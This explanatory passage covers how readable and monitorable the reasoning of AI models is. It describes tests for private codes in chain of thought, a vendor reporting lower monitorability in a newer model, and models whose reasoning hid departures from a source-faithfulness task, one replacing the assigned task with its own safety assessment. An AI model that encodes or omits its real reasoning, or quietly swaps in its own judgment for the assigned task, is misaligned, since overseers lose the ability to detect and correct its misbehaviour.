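*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a test that could help distinguish these possibilities. The researchers cut off a solution to a word problem before its answer and ask a model to predict where the reasoning is heading. They measure how well other models do this and, separately, how well models follow their own reasoning. If the model that wrote the text succeeded where others failed, the text would probably contain a private code. If none succeeded, the text would probably contain little information about the answer.

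The drift isn't inevitable. The essay's author judged GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 progressively easier to read, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI corrected the problem deliberately. Such comparisons depend on how legibility is measured, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define it inconsistently. Some ask an AI judge whether a person could follow the text, some look for meaningless passages, and others ask people to check.

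### What outsiders can't see

Several providers show users only a summary of the reasoning. A hint missing from the summary may still be in the original text, so outsiders can't use summaries to establish what a model wrote. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes an accidental exception to American companies' practice of hiding raw reasoning. With its reasoning setting off, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote what appeared to be its raw chain of thought into its visible answers on almost every call, in one case for about 960 lines. This could be a habit carried over from reasoning mode, like the "wait" and "hmm" that Qwen3 wrote with reasoning off. But the model may also have needed the text to work out the formal proofs about software that it was asked to write.

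Companies also publish little about how they train their models, which makes changes between models hard to explain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was unintentional. Outsiders would need to know Astra's accuracy without written reasoning and details of the rewards used in its training to tell whether it has less need to write or is just less inclined to.

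Models that fail in similar ways can leave different things out of their reasoning, even when their full reasoning is available. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that departed from a task requiring them to stay faithful to source documents. GPT-4o's reasoning mostly discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned the departure. Claude's reasoning usually contained a safety assessment in place of the assigned task. The two models' answers had the same fault, but a reader who didn't know the original instruction would not notice anything missing from Claude's reasoning.
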